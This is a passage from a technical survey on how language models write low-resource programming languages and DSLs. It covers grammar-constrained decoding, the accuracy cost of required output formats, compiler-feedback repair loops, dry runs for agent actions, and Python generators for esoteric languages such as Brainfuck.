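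Designers of new languages could see the same collapse if they enforce a grammar that differs from TOML's in one small rule. A grammar that bans the space is incomplete for TOML, but it would be complete for a new language with that rule. The prompts asked for ordinary TOML, so explaining the rule might have helped, but it is easier to accept the spacing that models normally write.

### Learning a grammar from past queries

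The designer of an action language has its grammar from the start, but an agent that queries a commercial service often has to use a language whose grammar the vendor has never published. Cheang, Hulette and colleagues searched 416 Amazon Web Services interfaces and found 59 different DSLs (*Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees*, 2026).

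The Autogrammar agent writes a grammar from documentation and from logs of queries that the service accepted or rejected. Claude Opus 4.6 proposes a grammar, tests it on the logged queries and revises it. Fixed rules prevent wasted work, such as testing the same grammar twice on unchanged data. The researchers tried the agent on the query languages of Amazon CloudWatch, Dynatrace and Datadog, three software-monitoring services.

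On queries that Autogrammar had not seen, its grammars' rejections were almost always right for CloudWatch (99.9% precision) and Dynatrace (100%). Precision was 91% for Datadog, whose logs held only 17 invalid queries. The grammars caught only about 56% of the invalid CloudWatch queries and 51% of the invalid Dynatrace ones. Given Biagiola and colleagues' results, letting some errors through seems better than using a stricter grammar that blocks correct programs.

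The logs mattered much more than the documentation. Without the logs, precision in CloudWatch fell to 11%. Removing the documentation caused no significant loss in CloudWatch or Datadog and a small loss in Dynatrace.

Cheang and colleagues then tested whether a learned grammar helps models write queries. Six models attempted ten real tasks in the CloudWatch language, 100 times each. On eight of the ten tasks, the grammar significantly increased the share of queries that ran. It did as well as the grammar CloudWatch's own team maintains, and better on one task.

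This is weaker evidence for masking than it seems. The software checked each finished query rather than blocking tokens, and asked for another if the check failed, up to five attempts in total. The models without a grammar had no such check. A query counted as a success if it ran without an error, even if it didn't answer the question. CloudWatch accepts almost any text as a filter, including "xyzzy foo bar", so a query can run and still be useless. The experiment shows that a learned grammar can filter out many failures, but not how often the remaining queries were correct.

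### The cost of asking for a format

The answers in all of these experiments were programs or files. Agents also have to put other kinds of answers into a fixed format, usually JSON, and this can reduce their accuracy. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues found that strict formats tended to hurt models on reasoning tasks but could help with classification, where a format rules out answers that aren't on the list. Models kept nearly all their accuracy when they answered in ordinary language first and then converted the answer.

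It was unclear whether the loss came from the mask or from the request for a format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two. They define the format tax as the score in free text minus the score in the required format. Ten models answered competition maths problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The researchers also tested writing quality for some of the models. For each format they compared three conditions:

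1. The prompt contains only the task.
2. The prompt also asks for the format.
3. The prompt is the same as in the second condition, and a mask enforces the format.

Across the six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and applying the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant loss or gain, and in 36 of those the effect was already present before the mask was applied. Better masking algorithms could therefore recover only a small part of the loss. Adding examples or a description of the format to the prompt didn't remove the loss either.

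One likely cause is that asking for a format shortens the model's working. Formatted answers were shorter than free-form ones in 71% of cases, typically by about 160 tokens. Correct answers most often became wrong when the format made the response much shorter or much longer.

Recent closed models mostly did not lose accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored 1 to 3 points higher on average with a requested format, although the older GPT-5 nano scored 5 points lower. The three newer models are small or inexpensive, so limited size does not make the loss inevitable. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether special training or greater general ability had removed it.

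Enforcing some formats with a mask lowered correctness again in one of these models, GPT-5.4 nano. Its score on the maths problems fell by 59 points when the mask required XML and by 29 when it required LaTeX, but rose by 2 when it required JSON. Under the XML mask, the model tended to write a placeholder, such as a promise to solve the problem, instead of the answer. With one combination of prompt and mask, GPT-5 nano scored 87% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 30%, so the grammar itself was usable. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 nano's training in structured output had concentrated on JSON.

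This exception matters for action languages because a custom grammar is not JSON. The other two newer models could not be compared, since their providers enforced only JSON. A model's good results with JSON tool calls are therefore weak evidence that it will do well under a custom grammar.

### Why studies of enforcement disagree

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about where the loss comes from. Three open models attempted 200 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark with their separate reasoning mode turned off. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

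| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Asking for JSON helped two models and lowered the third's score by about 3 points. Enforcing JSON lowered scores by between 1 and 25 points, although the figure for gpt-oss-20b is less reliable than the others.

Nguyen and colleagues got a different result when they gave open models identical prompts with and without a mask. On GSM8K and on puzzles about finding the last letters of several names, no model's average score was lower with the mask, and many scores were much higher. Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Verma's Llama model, went from 42% to 72% on GSM8K when a mask enforced the JSON requested in the prompt.

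Much of this disagreement comes from how the researchers scored malformed answers. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer only if the entire output had the required format, so a correct JSON object failed if it was inside a Markdown code fence or followed a paragraph of reasoning. For this reason, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K without the mask and 87% with it. When an output didn't parse, Lee and colleagues searched it for the answer, and they had another model judge the competition maths answers. Few answers were therefore lost to bad formatting, which left little for the mask to recover. Verma's Llama model was right 80.5% of the time when the prompt only requested JSON, so it can't have lost many answers to bad formatting either.

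The right kind of scoring depends on the software that reads the model's output. Strict scoring measures the results a builder will get if an agent's software rejects anything but pure JSON, but it overstates the benefit of a mask if one extra line of code can remove a code fence.

Room for reasoning may explain the rest. Nguyen and colleagues' JSON format had a reasoning field before the answer field. A model that is asked for JSON but not forced to produce it can also reason in plain text first, but a mask applied from the first token prevents this. If Verma's Llama model had relied on such reasoning, enforcement would have removed it, along with the correct answers it led to. This would be the same problem as the missing `isPalindrome`, because in both cases the grammar excludes an output that the scoring would have accepted. Verma's figures don't separate this explanation from others.

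However, Verma's results for tool calls fit it. On a benchmark that tests whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments, Llama-3.1-8B already wrote only valid calls, and enforcement left its accuracy unchanged at 55.5%. Simple calls need much less working out than maths problems. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but raised the share of correct calls only from 52% to 57.5%.

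A setup error can easily distort comparisons between free and constrained answers. Verma at first found that Qwen3-8B solved only 27% of the problems when it answered freely, although it normally solves over 90%. Its reasoning mode was still on, and most responses reached the length limit before giving an answer.

### Small models and valid but wrong actions

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, studied models small enough to run on a phone or laptop (up to 3 billion parameters). On short maths, logic and text tasks, forcing the models to output JSON containing only the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 62% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 20% to 11%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 50% to 89%.

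The effect was even clearer in a calendar task. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a request into a tool call with a title, date, time, duration, attendee and topic. All 200 calls were valid whether the prompt merely asked for JSON or a mask enforced the same structure, but the mask reduced the share with the right arguments from 91.5% to 48%. Almost every failure was a wrong duration. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid call for a 180-minute one. A calendar would accept this call without showing the agent or the user an error message.

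The proof that masking can't make a correct answer less likely seems to rule out such a drop. If the prompts really were the same, the mask must have blocked some correct calls that the validator accepted, possibly because a validator accepts JSON fields in any order and with any spacing, while constrained decoders often allow only one order and sometimes only certain spacing. Ray did not test this, but if it is the cause, a mask that allowed the model's usual layout would remove the loss.

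Enforcing a format doesn't always lower a small model's accuracy. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, did better with enforcement on the short tasks because it formatted so many answers badly without it. But accuracy fell from 39% to 24% for Qwen2.5-3B, the largest model tested, so the loss is not limited to the very smallest models.

Constraints can also improve the content of an answer if they contain information about the task. In the last-letter puzzles, Nguyen and colleagues compared a mask that allowed any text in the answer field with one that required exactly four letters, one for each name. Llama 3 8B's score stayed at 54% with the first mask and rose to 71% with the second. In one published example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the stricter mask made it add the missing letter.

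### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The most consistent way to reduce the loss in correctness is to let the model finish reasoning before the format applies. Suppose the user asks the office assistant to send Ben whichever file is longer. If the mask starts with the first token, the model has to write `SEND` and immediately choose `report.pdf` or `budget.xlsx`. If the mask starts later, the model can first compare the files' lengths in plain text.

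Lee and colleagues tested two ways to let open models work out an answer before formatting it. In the first, the model answered freely, then put its answer into the required format in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with a single formatted response and reduced it in two. In the second, the model used a separate reasoning mode before writing the formatted answer, which improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11. The second call also recovered some of the writing quality lost to formatting, but the reasoning mode did not.

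Nguyen and colleagues let the model reason in plain text, then turned on the mask when it was about to stop, so that it gave a short JSON answer in the same response. The table compares the percentage of last-letter puzzles answered correctly with this method and with a mask that covered the whole response, including a JSON field for the reasoning.

| Model | Masked from the start | Masked after reasoning |
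|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 71 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44 | 57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80 | 76 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93 | 96 |

The difference is very large for some small models and slight for the largest one. Qwen3-8B did better when the mask covered everything. The mask alone did not cause these gaps, because the prompts also differed: each had to describe its own format. Switching within a response added fewer than 15 tokens, while a second call nearly doubled the total number of tokens.

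In a smaller test by Ray, four small models gave correct, usable answers 27% of the time when a mask required the answer immediately, and 41% of the time when they solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards. They reached 37% when the format left room for a short explanation before the answer.

Many current agents already let the model reason in free text and apply the grammar only once it starts a tool call. For them, the remaining risk is mostly that the action will be valid but wrong. A builder can measure this by running the same tasks with and without the grammar constraint and counting correct actions separately from valid ones. Lee and colleagues caution against applying their figures to code or function calls, where a grammar can encode what makes an answer correct as well as its format.

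## Repairing code with compiler and interpreter feedback

A mask blocks an invalid token without giving the model a reason. A repair loop lets the model finish its program, checks the result and puts any error message in the next prompt:

1. The model writes a program.
2. Other software compiles the program, runs it, or both.
3. If this fails, the software gives the model the program and the error message and asks for a corrected version.
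4. The loop ends when a version passes or the model has used up a fixed number of tries.

If the office assistant writes `SEND budget.xlsx TO archive`, a parser can return the message "expected ana or ben, found archive", which explains the mistake even if the prompt didn't include the grammar. Repairing code this way also works with closed models, because it doesn't require access to their token probabilities.

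Limiting the number of tries prevents endless cycles in which each repair introduces a new fault. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) allowed up to ten repairs in several coding tools with three inexpensive models, and the first three or four brought most of the gain. Some of that gain came from information that could have been in the first prompt. In one tool, the first repair increased the number of completed tasks almost tenfold when the first prompt left out the tests, but by about 5% when it included them.

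Stronger models may benefit from more rounds of repair on harder tasks. In *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026), models used build logs to repair failed software builds. GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max improved more in the third round than in the second, while other models mostly stopped improving after the second.

### What error messages reveal

A syntax error usually gives a location and the symbol the parser expected there. A name or type error identifies the unknown function or the value of the wrong type. A failed test shows that the output was wrong for a particular input, but not which line caused it.

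These differences affect how often models succeed in repairing code. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four chances to repair their Python solutions to HumanEval problems. They fixed about 77% of undefined names and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of wrong outputs. Syntax errors may be harder to fix in an unfamiliar language, because a message that only rejects `return` in a Gleam program does not explain what to write instead.

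Messages can also point to the wrong problem. In an example from *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), a compiler reports a syntax error in a file that contains only prose, when the real problem is that there is no code. In an example from *FeedbackEval* (2025), the compiler feedback mentioned unused arguments, and the model's repair left the real fault in place. The test feedback identified mismatched arguments in a call, which the model then fixed.

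Developers can add checks for mistakes that a compiler accepts. *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes Datalog, a logic-based query language. The system uses rules to correct unambiguous syntax errors and returns the others to the model. Once a program parses, the system uses more rules to check it for known mistakes, such as arguments in the wrong order, before running it.

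A compiler can't detect that a valid command such as `SEND report.pdf TO ben` sends the wrong file, and tests catch only the mistakes they cover. Even with good feedback, a model may fail to fix its program. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for a company's DSL, found that letting the model compile and run its program helped more than any other measure. Up to 98% of programs compiled, but the best setup earned only partial credit on 40 of 100 tasks, even though the model saw both compiler errors and graded results.

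### GPT-5 learns to write Idris

*Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested how far a repair loop can make up for a lack of training data. The study used Idris, a functional language with a very strict type system and about 2,300 GitHub repositories, a tenth as many as Racket. GPT-5 attempted 56 Idris exercises from Exercism, a website for practising programming. An exercise counted as solved only if the program passed all of Exercism's tests.

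Without help, GPT-5 solved 22 exercises, or 39%, compared with 45 of the 50 available in Python and 35 of the 47 available in Erlang. Li and Krishnamachari then tried several kinds of help separately on the exercises it had failed.

| Help with the unsolved exercises | Total solved, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 (39%) |
| Exercism's error messages, one round | 27 (48%) |
| Exercism's error messages, five rounds | 27 (48%) |
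| A guide to common mistakes that GPT-5 wrote from its own errors | 30 (54%) |
| Idris reference manual | 34 (61%) |
| Compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 (96%) |

The paper's counts differ by one in places, with 22 or 23 exercises solved at the start, but this hardly affects the result.

About two thirds of the compiler errors in the first attempts were undefined names or names that could refer to several definitions. Only 11 of roughly 350 were type mismatches, although a compiler that cannot resolve a name may stop before checking types. A compiler message identifies the wrong name in a specific program, whereas a manual describes the language in general. In one exercise, GPT-5 called functions that did not exist and wrote the line `| otherwise = "Whatever."`, a form familiar from Haskell. After five rounds, it had replaced that form with `if` and `else` branches and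 defined the missing functions.

The loop also allowed many more attempts, so the difference between 61% and 96% does not cleanly compare documentation with compiler messages. Li and Krishnamachari did not test 20 attempts without messages. Extra attempts alone probably don't explain most of the gain, since five rounds with Exercism's messages solved no more exercises than one round. The loop also gave GPT-5 the results of the exercises' tests, so 96% does not show how well its programs would handle cases outside those tests. Its training data may also have included some published solutions.

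In Shen and colleagues' Cangjie experiments, agents saw the results of public tests while they worked but were scored on private tests. When Qwen3-Max translated 165 Java programs into Cangjie, it got none right without help, 41% with up to five searches of the documentation, and 72% when it could also browse the manual and run code.

The most useful kind of help may depend on how common a language is. In *Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (DL4Code workshop, NeurIPS 2025), Singh, Hasanbeig and colleagues at Microsoft compared retrieval, agent designs, tool calling and feedback-guided generation. Tool calling, which lets a model use other software while it works, was particularly effective in low-resource languages and worked better there than in high-resource ones. High-resource languages benefited more from retrieval and agent designs, which the researchers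 attribute to the models' greater familiarity with those languages. This supports giving models tools for rare languages, but it supports repair loops only indirectly, because the researchers treated feedback as a separate technique.

### The message or the extra attempt

A repair loop gives the model feedback and another attempt, and the extra attempt alone may account for much of the improvement. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) reports a test of this with three small Qwen models on 378 Python exercises. A model that failed an exercise had up to eight retries. Some retries repeated only the original prompt. Others added the failed program, either with just a notice that it was incorrect or with the failing input and the expected and actual outputs. The table shows the percentage of exercises solved.

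| Model size | No retries | Original prompt only | Program and bare notice | Program and test output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 |

Test output made no statistically significant difference compared with a bare notice of failure, although it seems to help a great deal compared with no retries. The two smaller models did better when they started again without seeing their failed program. When they saw it, they often copied it. Across the three models, 33–68% of these retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% of the fresh ones. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), by contrast, found that concrete counterexamples from executed tests did help small models.

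Larger models seem to make better use of feedback. In Arimbur's tests, Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of the HumanEval problems with four rounds of repair and 90.9% with five independent attempts, which used twice as many tokens. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.8% with repair and 79.9% with independent attempts. The two methods used different temperatures, so feedback may not account for the whole difference.

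All these models could already write Python. A model that uses a `return` statement in Gleam, which has none, will probably repeat the mistake in every fresh attempt, so error messages should matter more in unfamiliar languages. They are not always enough. Five rounds of repair brought only small gains in the esoteric languages that Sharma and Chopra tested, although agents with unlimited interpreter runs did much better.

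### Compiler feedback during editing

In ITPro's *‘AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training’*, Krishnamachari says the Idris method could work elsewhere, given clear and correct feedback. Steyert-Woods found that providing such feedback can take a lot of work even for an established DSL. If a CircleCI file parsed but meant the wrong thing, he wanted agents to find out while editing it rather than from a failed build.

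CircleCI already had a command that sends a file to the real compiler, but the command needed a network connection, did not report where errors were, and ran only when the agent called it. Steyert-Woods therefore used a language server, a program that checks a file as someone edits it. After each change, the server's messages went directly into the context of Anthropic's Claude.

The existing language server was out of date and sometimes reported false errors. Steyert-Woods considers a false message worse than none, because an agent will "fix" code that already works. He had Claude compare the server's behaviour with the source code of CircleCI's two compilers and with nearly 700 compiler test files. He also ran the server on 599 working configuration files in daily use. It reported 770 errors, and fixing a single bug removed 484 of them. The bug had made the server look for certain shared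 packages in the wrong place, report them as missing, and reject everything that used them.

After about a month of such fixes, Claude took one pass to replace the several-thousand-line program that generated the web app's build configuration with an ordinary configuration file. The new build succeeded on its first run. Steyert-Woods credits the feedback, but this was one project, and he did not repeat it without the language server.

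A compiler normally needs a complete program, so a mistake early in a long file can lead to many others before the model gets any feedback. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, found a way to compile unfinished Rust code. Suppose a model has written:

```
let tag = &msg[..8];     // tag refers to part of msg
msg.drain(..8);          // removes that part from msg
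let prio = tag.
```

Rust does not allow a program to change `msg` if it will use `tag` later. The final dot makes the error unavoidable because the program must then use `tag` again. The software fills in the missing parts with placeholders, compiles the result and returns the error immediately, so the model can go back and make `tag` a separate copy. A mask would only block the dot, so the model could not change the earlier lines and would have to extend `tag` into a longer name.

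Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested this with seven models that translated C code into Rust or wrote code using recently changed libraries. In most combinations of model and task, more programs compiled and more were correct than with feedback on finished files.

### Languages without a checker

Microsoft (2025) advises developers who use Copilot with a DSL to feed compiler errors back to the model, but notes that many new DSLs lack a mature language server. The designer of an action language can generate a parser from its grammar, but has to write the checks for names, types and permissions separately.

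Checks on generated code can be simple. *MANTRA* (2026) uses a purpose-built DSL to describe the rules that an agent must follow. When a model's output does not parse, the software returns the error message and the exact text that caused it. The loop also catches wrong tool names and arguments of the wrong type, which are common risks in any action language.

### Dry runs for agent actions

When a test program fails, the only costs are time and tokens. An agent's command may take effect before the error appears. Suppose the office assistant writes two commands, and the second contains a misspelled name:

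```
SEND budget.xlsx TO ana
SEND budget.xlsx TO bne
```

If the software runs the first command before it checks the second, Ana receives the budget before the model corrects `bne` to `ben`. If the software then runs both commands again, she receives it a second time. The software can avoid this by checking the whole plan before running any of it. If a command still fails while the plan is running, the error message should list the commands that have already taken effect, so that the model repairs only the rest.

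Some problems, such as a deleted file or a full folder, do not show up in the text of a command. To find them, a dry run checks the current state and reports what the command would do, without doing it. For example, the file-copying program rsync can list the files it would copy or delete. In many databases, an agent can make a change inside a transaction, count the affected rows and then cancel the transaction. Email has no such mechanism, so the software has to predict the effect of `SEND` and might return "would send budget.xlsx to Ben Carter, outside the company".

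Shen and colleagues' agents similarly had one tool for trying out pieces of code and another for submitting a solution. An agent that changes real files could likewise experiment on copies. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), structural checks before execution also catch mismatches between tools more consistently than unstructured criticism does.

A dry run's predictions can be wrong, and permissions or files can change before the real command runs, so the software has to check them again at that point. A dry run also doesn't show whether a valid command is the one the user wanted, so the user or a separate check has to compare the predicted effect with the original request before the command takes effect.

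## Writing the rare language through a familiar one

Documentation, masks and error messages all help a model write the rare language itself. Another approach is for the model to write Python, or some other language it knows well, while a program turns this into the rare language. The familiar language is then the host language. Suppose the user asks the office assistant to send both files to Ben. The model could write:

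```
for file in ["report.pdf", "budget.xlsx"]:
    print(f"SEND {file} TO ben")
```

Running this prints two valid commands, `SEND report.pdf TO ben` and `SEND budget.xlsx TO ben`. The office language has no loops, but it doesn't need them here because the Python loop finishes before the commands reach the office software.

This short program is a generator, meaning a program that outputs another program, and writing one is a form of metaprogramming. Alternatively, people can build a translator in advance. The model then writes in a restricted form of Python, and the translator converts this into the target language. Someone who knows the target language has to build the translator, but afterwards the model hardly needs to know that language. A generator needs no preparation, but the model must know the target language well enough to write the lines that produce it, such as the one with `SEND`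 above.

In both methods, ordinary software does the last step, but in Sharma and Chopra's tests, the models that planned in pseudocode still had to write the esoteric code themselves.

### A generator for Brainfuck

The following Python program generates `+++>++[<+>-]<.`, the earlier Brainfuck example that adds 3 and 2:

```
class BF:
    def __init__(self):
        self.code, self.pos = "", 0
    def go(self, cell):
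        step = cell - self.pos
        self.code += ">" * step + "<" * -step
        self.pos = cell
    def add(self, cell, n):
        self.go(cell); self.code += "+" * n
    def move(self, src, dst):
        self.go(src); self.code += "["
        self.go(dst); self.code += "+"
        self.go(src); self.code += "-]"
    def show(self, cell):
        self.go(cell); self.code += "."
```

A, B = 0, 1
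bf = BF()
bf.add(A, 3); bf.add(B, 2); bf.move(B, A); bf.show(A)
print(bf.code)
```

The variable `pos` records which cell the Brainfuck pointer is on. Before each operation, `go` compares `pos` with the cell the operation needs and writes the arrows to get there. (In Python, repeating a string a negative number of times gives an empty string, so only one kind of arrow appears.) After `move(B, A)`, the pointer is on B, so `show(A)` first writes the `<` that is easy to forget when writing Brainfuck by hand. If B has to move to cell 5, changing one number corrects every arrow in the program.

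The generator still has to model the target language correctly. It tracks the pointer's position reliably only if each loop ends on the cell where it began, so `move` returns to `src` before closing the bracket. If a model adds a loop that ends on a different cell, all the arrows after it may be wrong.

### Six agents and four esoteric languages

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested six coding agents on four of the five languages in EsoLang-Bench. They left out the fifth, Unlambda, because its interpreter was too slow.

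For each language, an agent worked through the same 80 problems in a fixed order in a single session. It could keep files in a folder from one problem to the next, run shell commands, and test programs in a local interpreter any number of times. It could then submit up to three programs per problem. A problem counted as solved only if one of them passed all six tests, whose inputs and expected outputs the agent never saw. The prompt contained a reference card for the language but no solved problems and no suggestion to write generators.

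The table shows the number of problems solved out of 80.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% |

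The same six agents scored within 7 percentage points of each other on SWE-Bench Verified, which asks agents to fix problems in real Python projects. The spread here is much wider, and it is not due to chance, since two further sessions per agent and language gave nearly the same counts. The agents ran in three different coding tools, but this explains little of the spread. When Sharma and colleagues moved Opus and GPT-5.4 to the tool that Kimi used, their Brainfuck and Befunge-98 scores fell by only one or two problems. Kimi's score is less certain, because the published settings list its model as `kimi-k2-thinking`, the name of an older Kimi model.

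According to the logs, Opus, one of the best agents, wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, its handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. Opus then wrote a small Python library much like the class above, but with named cells, branches and decimal arithmetic that keeps each digit in its own cell. The library generated a program of 24,500 characters that passed every test, and Opus reused the library for later problems. In another recorded session with looser rules, Opus planned to compute the least common multiple of two numbers using the routines it already had for multiplication and the greatest common divisor.

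Before attempting the first Whitespace problem, Opus wrote an 84-line generator that turns readable commands such as `push` and `add` into the right spaces, tabs and line breaks. This removes the main obstacle models had faced in Whitespace, because visible text in the generator does no harm as long as none reaches the output.

### Forbidding generators

Strong agents might have solved these problems without generators. To test this, Sharma and colleagues required Opus and GPT-5.4 to write Brainfuck and Befunge-98 directly in some runs, and specified the host language in others. The table shows the results for Brainfuck, again out of 80.

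| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator in Python | 64 | 79 |
| Generator in JavaScript | 63 | 77 |
| Generator in Rust | 55 | 79 |
| Writing Brainfuck directly | 27 | 29 |

Scores in Befunge-98 also fell sharply without generators. The choice of host language mattered much less, although Opus solved nine fewer problems with Rust than with Python. The agents needed a language they knew well, with variables and functions, but it did not have to be Python.

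The experiment probably overstates the effect of generators. To prevent agents from secretly running a generator, the researchers also took away the shell, which agents could otherwise use for test scripts and other checks. Some of the drop may come from losing those checks.

The result also doesn't extend to every rare language. Shakespeare programs consist of English sentences, and the strongest agents could write them directly, so they didn't rely mainly on generators. GPT-5.4 still solved all 80 problems. Most DSLs are closer to Shakespeare than to Brainfuck, because their commands have names and their programs are short. A generator will probably help less with commands like `SEND budget.xlsx TO ben` than with thousands of Brainfuck's plus signs and arrows, unless the task requires many similar commands.

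### Advice or working code

Weaker agents might fail because they don't think of writing a generator, or because they can't write one that works. To distinguish these explanations, Sharma and colleagues gave three agents two kinds of help, both based mainly on Opus's sessions. The first was written advice to treat Python as a compiler, keep numbers as decimal digits, build reusable parts, and fix the generator rather than its output. The second added a library of helper code to this advice, but no solved problems.

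| Agent and language | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

With the library, Sonnet solved as many Brainfuck problems as Opus. The advice alone had almost no effect. The agents generally accepted it and wrote generators, but the generators produced faulty code, or the agents skipped unusual test cases or patched the generated program by hand. Haiku could not make use of the library either.

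In Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mini's rise from 11 to 64 shows the value of a good debugging tool rather than ready-made generator code. The Brainfuck library contained code for building generators, but the only program in the Befunge-98 library was a simulator for checking candidate programs. The agents already had an interpreter, so it is unclear why a second one helped so much, though they could edit the simulator, for example to make it display each step.

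For someone building an agent around a cheaper model, providing a tested library in a familiar language seems more worthwhile than writing a longer explanation of the same method. The builder only has to write the library once, and could have a stronger model write it.

### Why GPT-5.4 had scored at most 11%

In Sharma and Chopra's earlier tests, GPT-5.4 solved at most 11% of the same problems in any esoteric language, at the same reasoning setting. Several differences between the two protocols could explain the gap:

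- The model had no tools and had to answer with the finished program, so it could not run a generator.
- It attempted each problem separately, so it could not build up a library.
- It could revise a program at most five times, whereas the agents could run as many tests as they wanted.

Better feedback on failures does not explain the agents' better results, because the agents had to invent their own tests, while the model in the earlier repair loops saw the real test inputs and expected outputs after every failed attempt. Both had documentation for the language.

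The Brainfuck scores roughly show how much each difference mattered. GPT-5.4 solved 5 problems with the best earlier method, 29 as an agent that had to write Brainfuck directly, and 79 as an agent that could use generators. About a third of the gain therefore came from more test runs and a continuous session, without generators. The true share may be higher, because the agents that wrote directly had no shell.

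But a workspace doesn't help every model. Haiku and Kimi had the same workspace as GPT-5.4 and solved four Brainfuck problems each. When Sharma and colleagues varied the limit on test runs from three per problem to unlimited, Opus solved more problems as the limit rose, while Haiku stayed near the bottom. The first release of EsoLang-Bench also included two agentic coding systems, and Sharma and Chopra reported that no configuration solved any Whitespace problems.

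Opus solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many output tokens as Sonnet, so the best agents did not succeed simply by writing more. Once Opus had a reusable method, each new problem took less work.

### SPEAC, a translator built by people

A model can only write a generator if it knows, or can find out, what correct code in the target language looks like. Mora, Wong and colleagues (2024) avoided this requirement with a method called SPEAC, described in *Synthetic Programming Elicitation for Text-to-Code in Very Low-Resource Programming and Formal Languages*. They applied it to UCLID5, a language for describing a system as a set of states and checking whether its behaviour meets a specification. Only a few hundred examples of UCLID5 code exist. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo for UCLID5 programs, none of 660 attempts parsed.

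Next, they asked the same models to solve the tasks in Python with a verification library that did not exist. The models had to invent its functions. Invented names are usually a nuisance, but here they showed what kind of library the models expected. Many answers defined a Python class with one method for the change from each state to the next, which is close to how a UCLID5 program works. Mora and colleagues made a restricted version of this style their intermediate language and wrote a compiler from it to UCLID5. The process has five steps:

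1. The model receives the task and a description of the intermediate language, and writes a Python class.
2. The software removes everything that the intermediate language does not allow and leaves holes where something is missing.
3. A constraint solver looks for type conflicts, replaces as little as possible with further holes, and fills those that have a clear solution.
4. If any holes remain, the model fills them in, and the software checks the program again.
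5. The compiler translates the finished program into UCLID5.

One task was to model a traffic light at a pedestrian crossing. GPT-3.5 declared the counter for the seconds as a string of six bits but then used it as an ordinary number, which UCLID5 does not allow:

```
self.count = BitVector(6)    # written by the model
self.count = int             # after automatic repair
```

The solver found that the rest of the program made sense if `count` was an integer, so the software changed the declaration without another call to the model. Such automatic changes might annoy a programmer who had chosen the type deliberately. Mora and colleagues argue that these changes suit models, whose mistakes would otherwise stop the program from compiling.

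The researchers compared SPEAC with other methods on 33 textbook exercises. One researcher rated each program that passed the compiler's checks from 1 (entirely wrong) to 5 (fully correct). A 4 meant only a few minor errors.

| Method and model | Passed the compiler's checks | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SPEAC, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 | 14 |
| SPEAC, GPT-4 Turbo | 24 | 19 |
| Three examples in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo | 4 | 4 |
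| Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 0 |
| Five rounds of compiler errors, either model | 0 | 0 |

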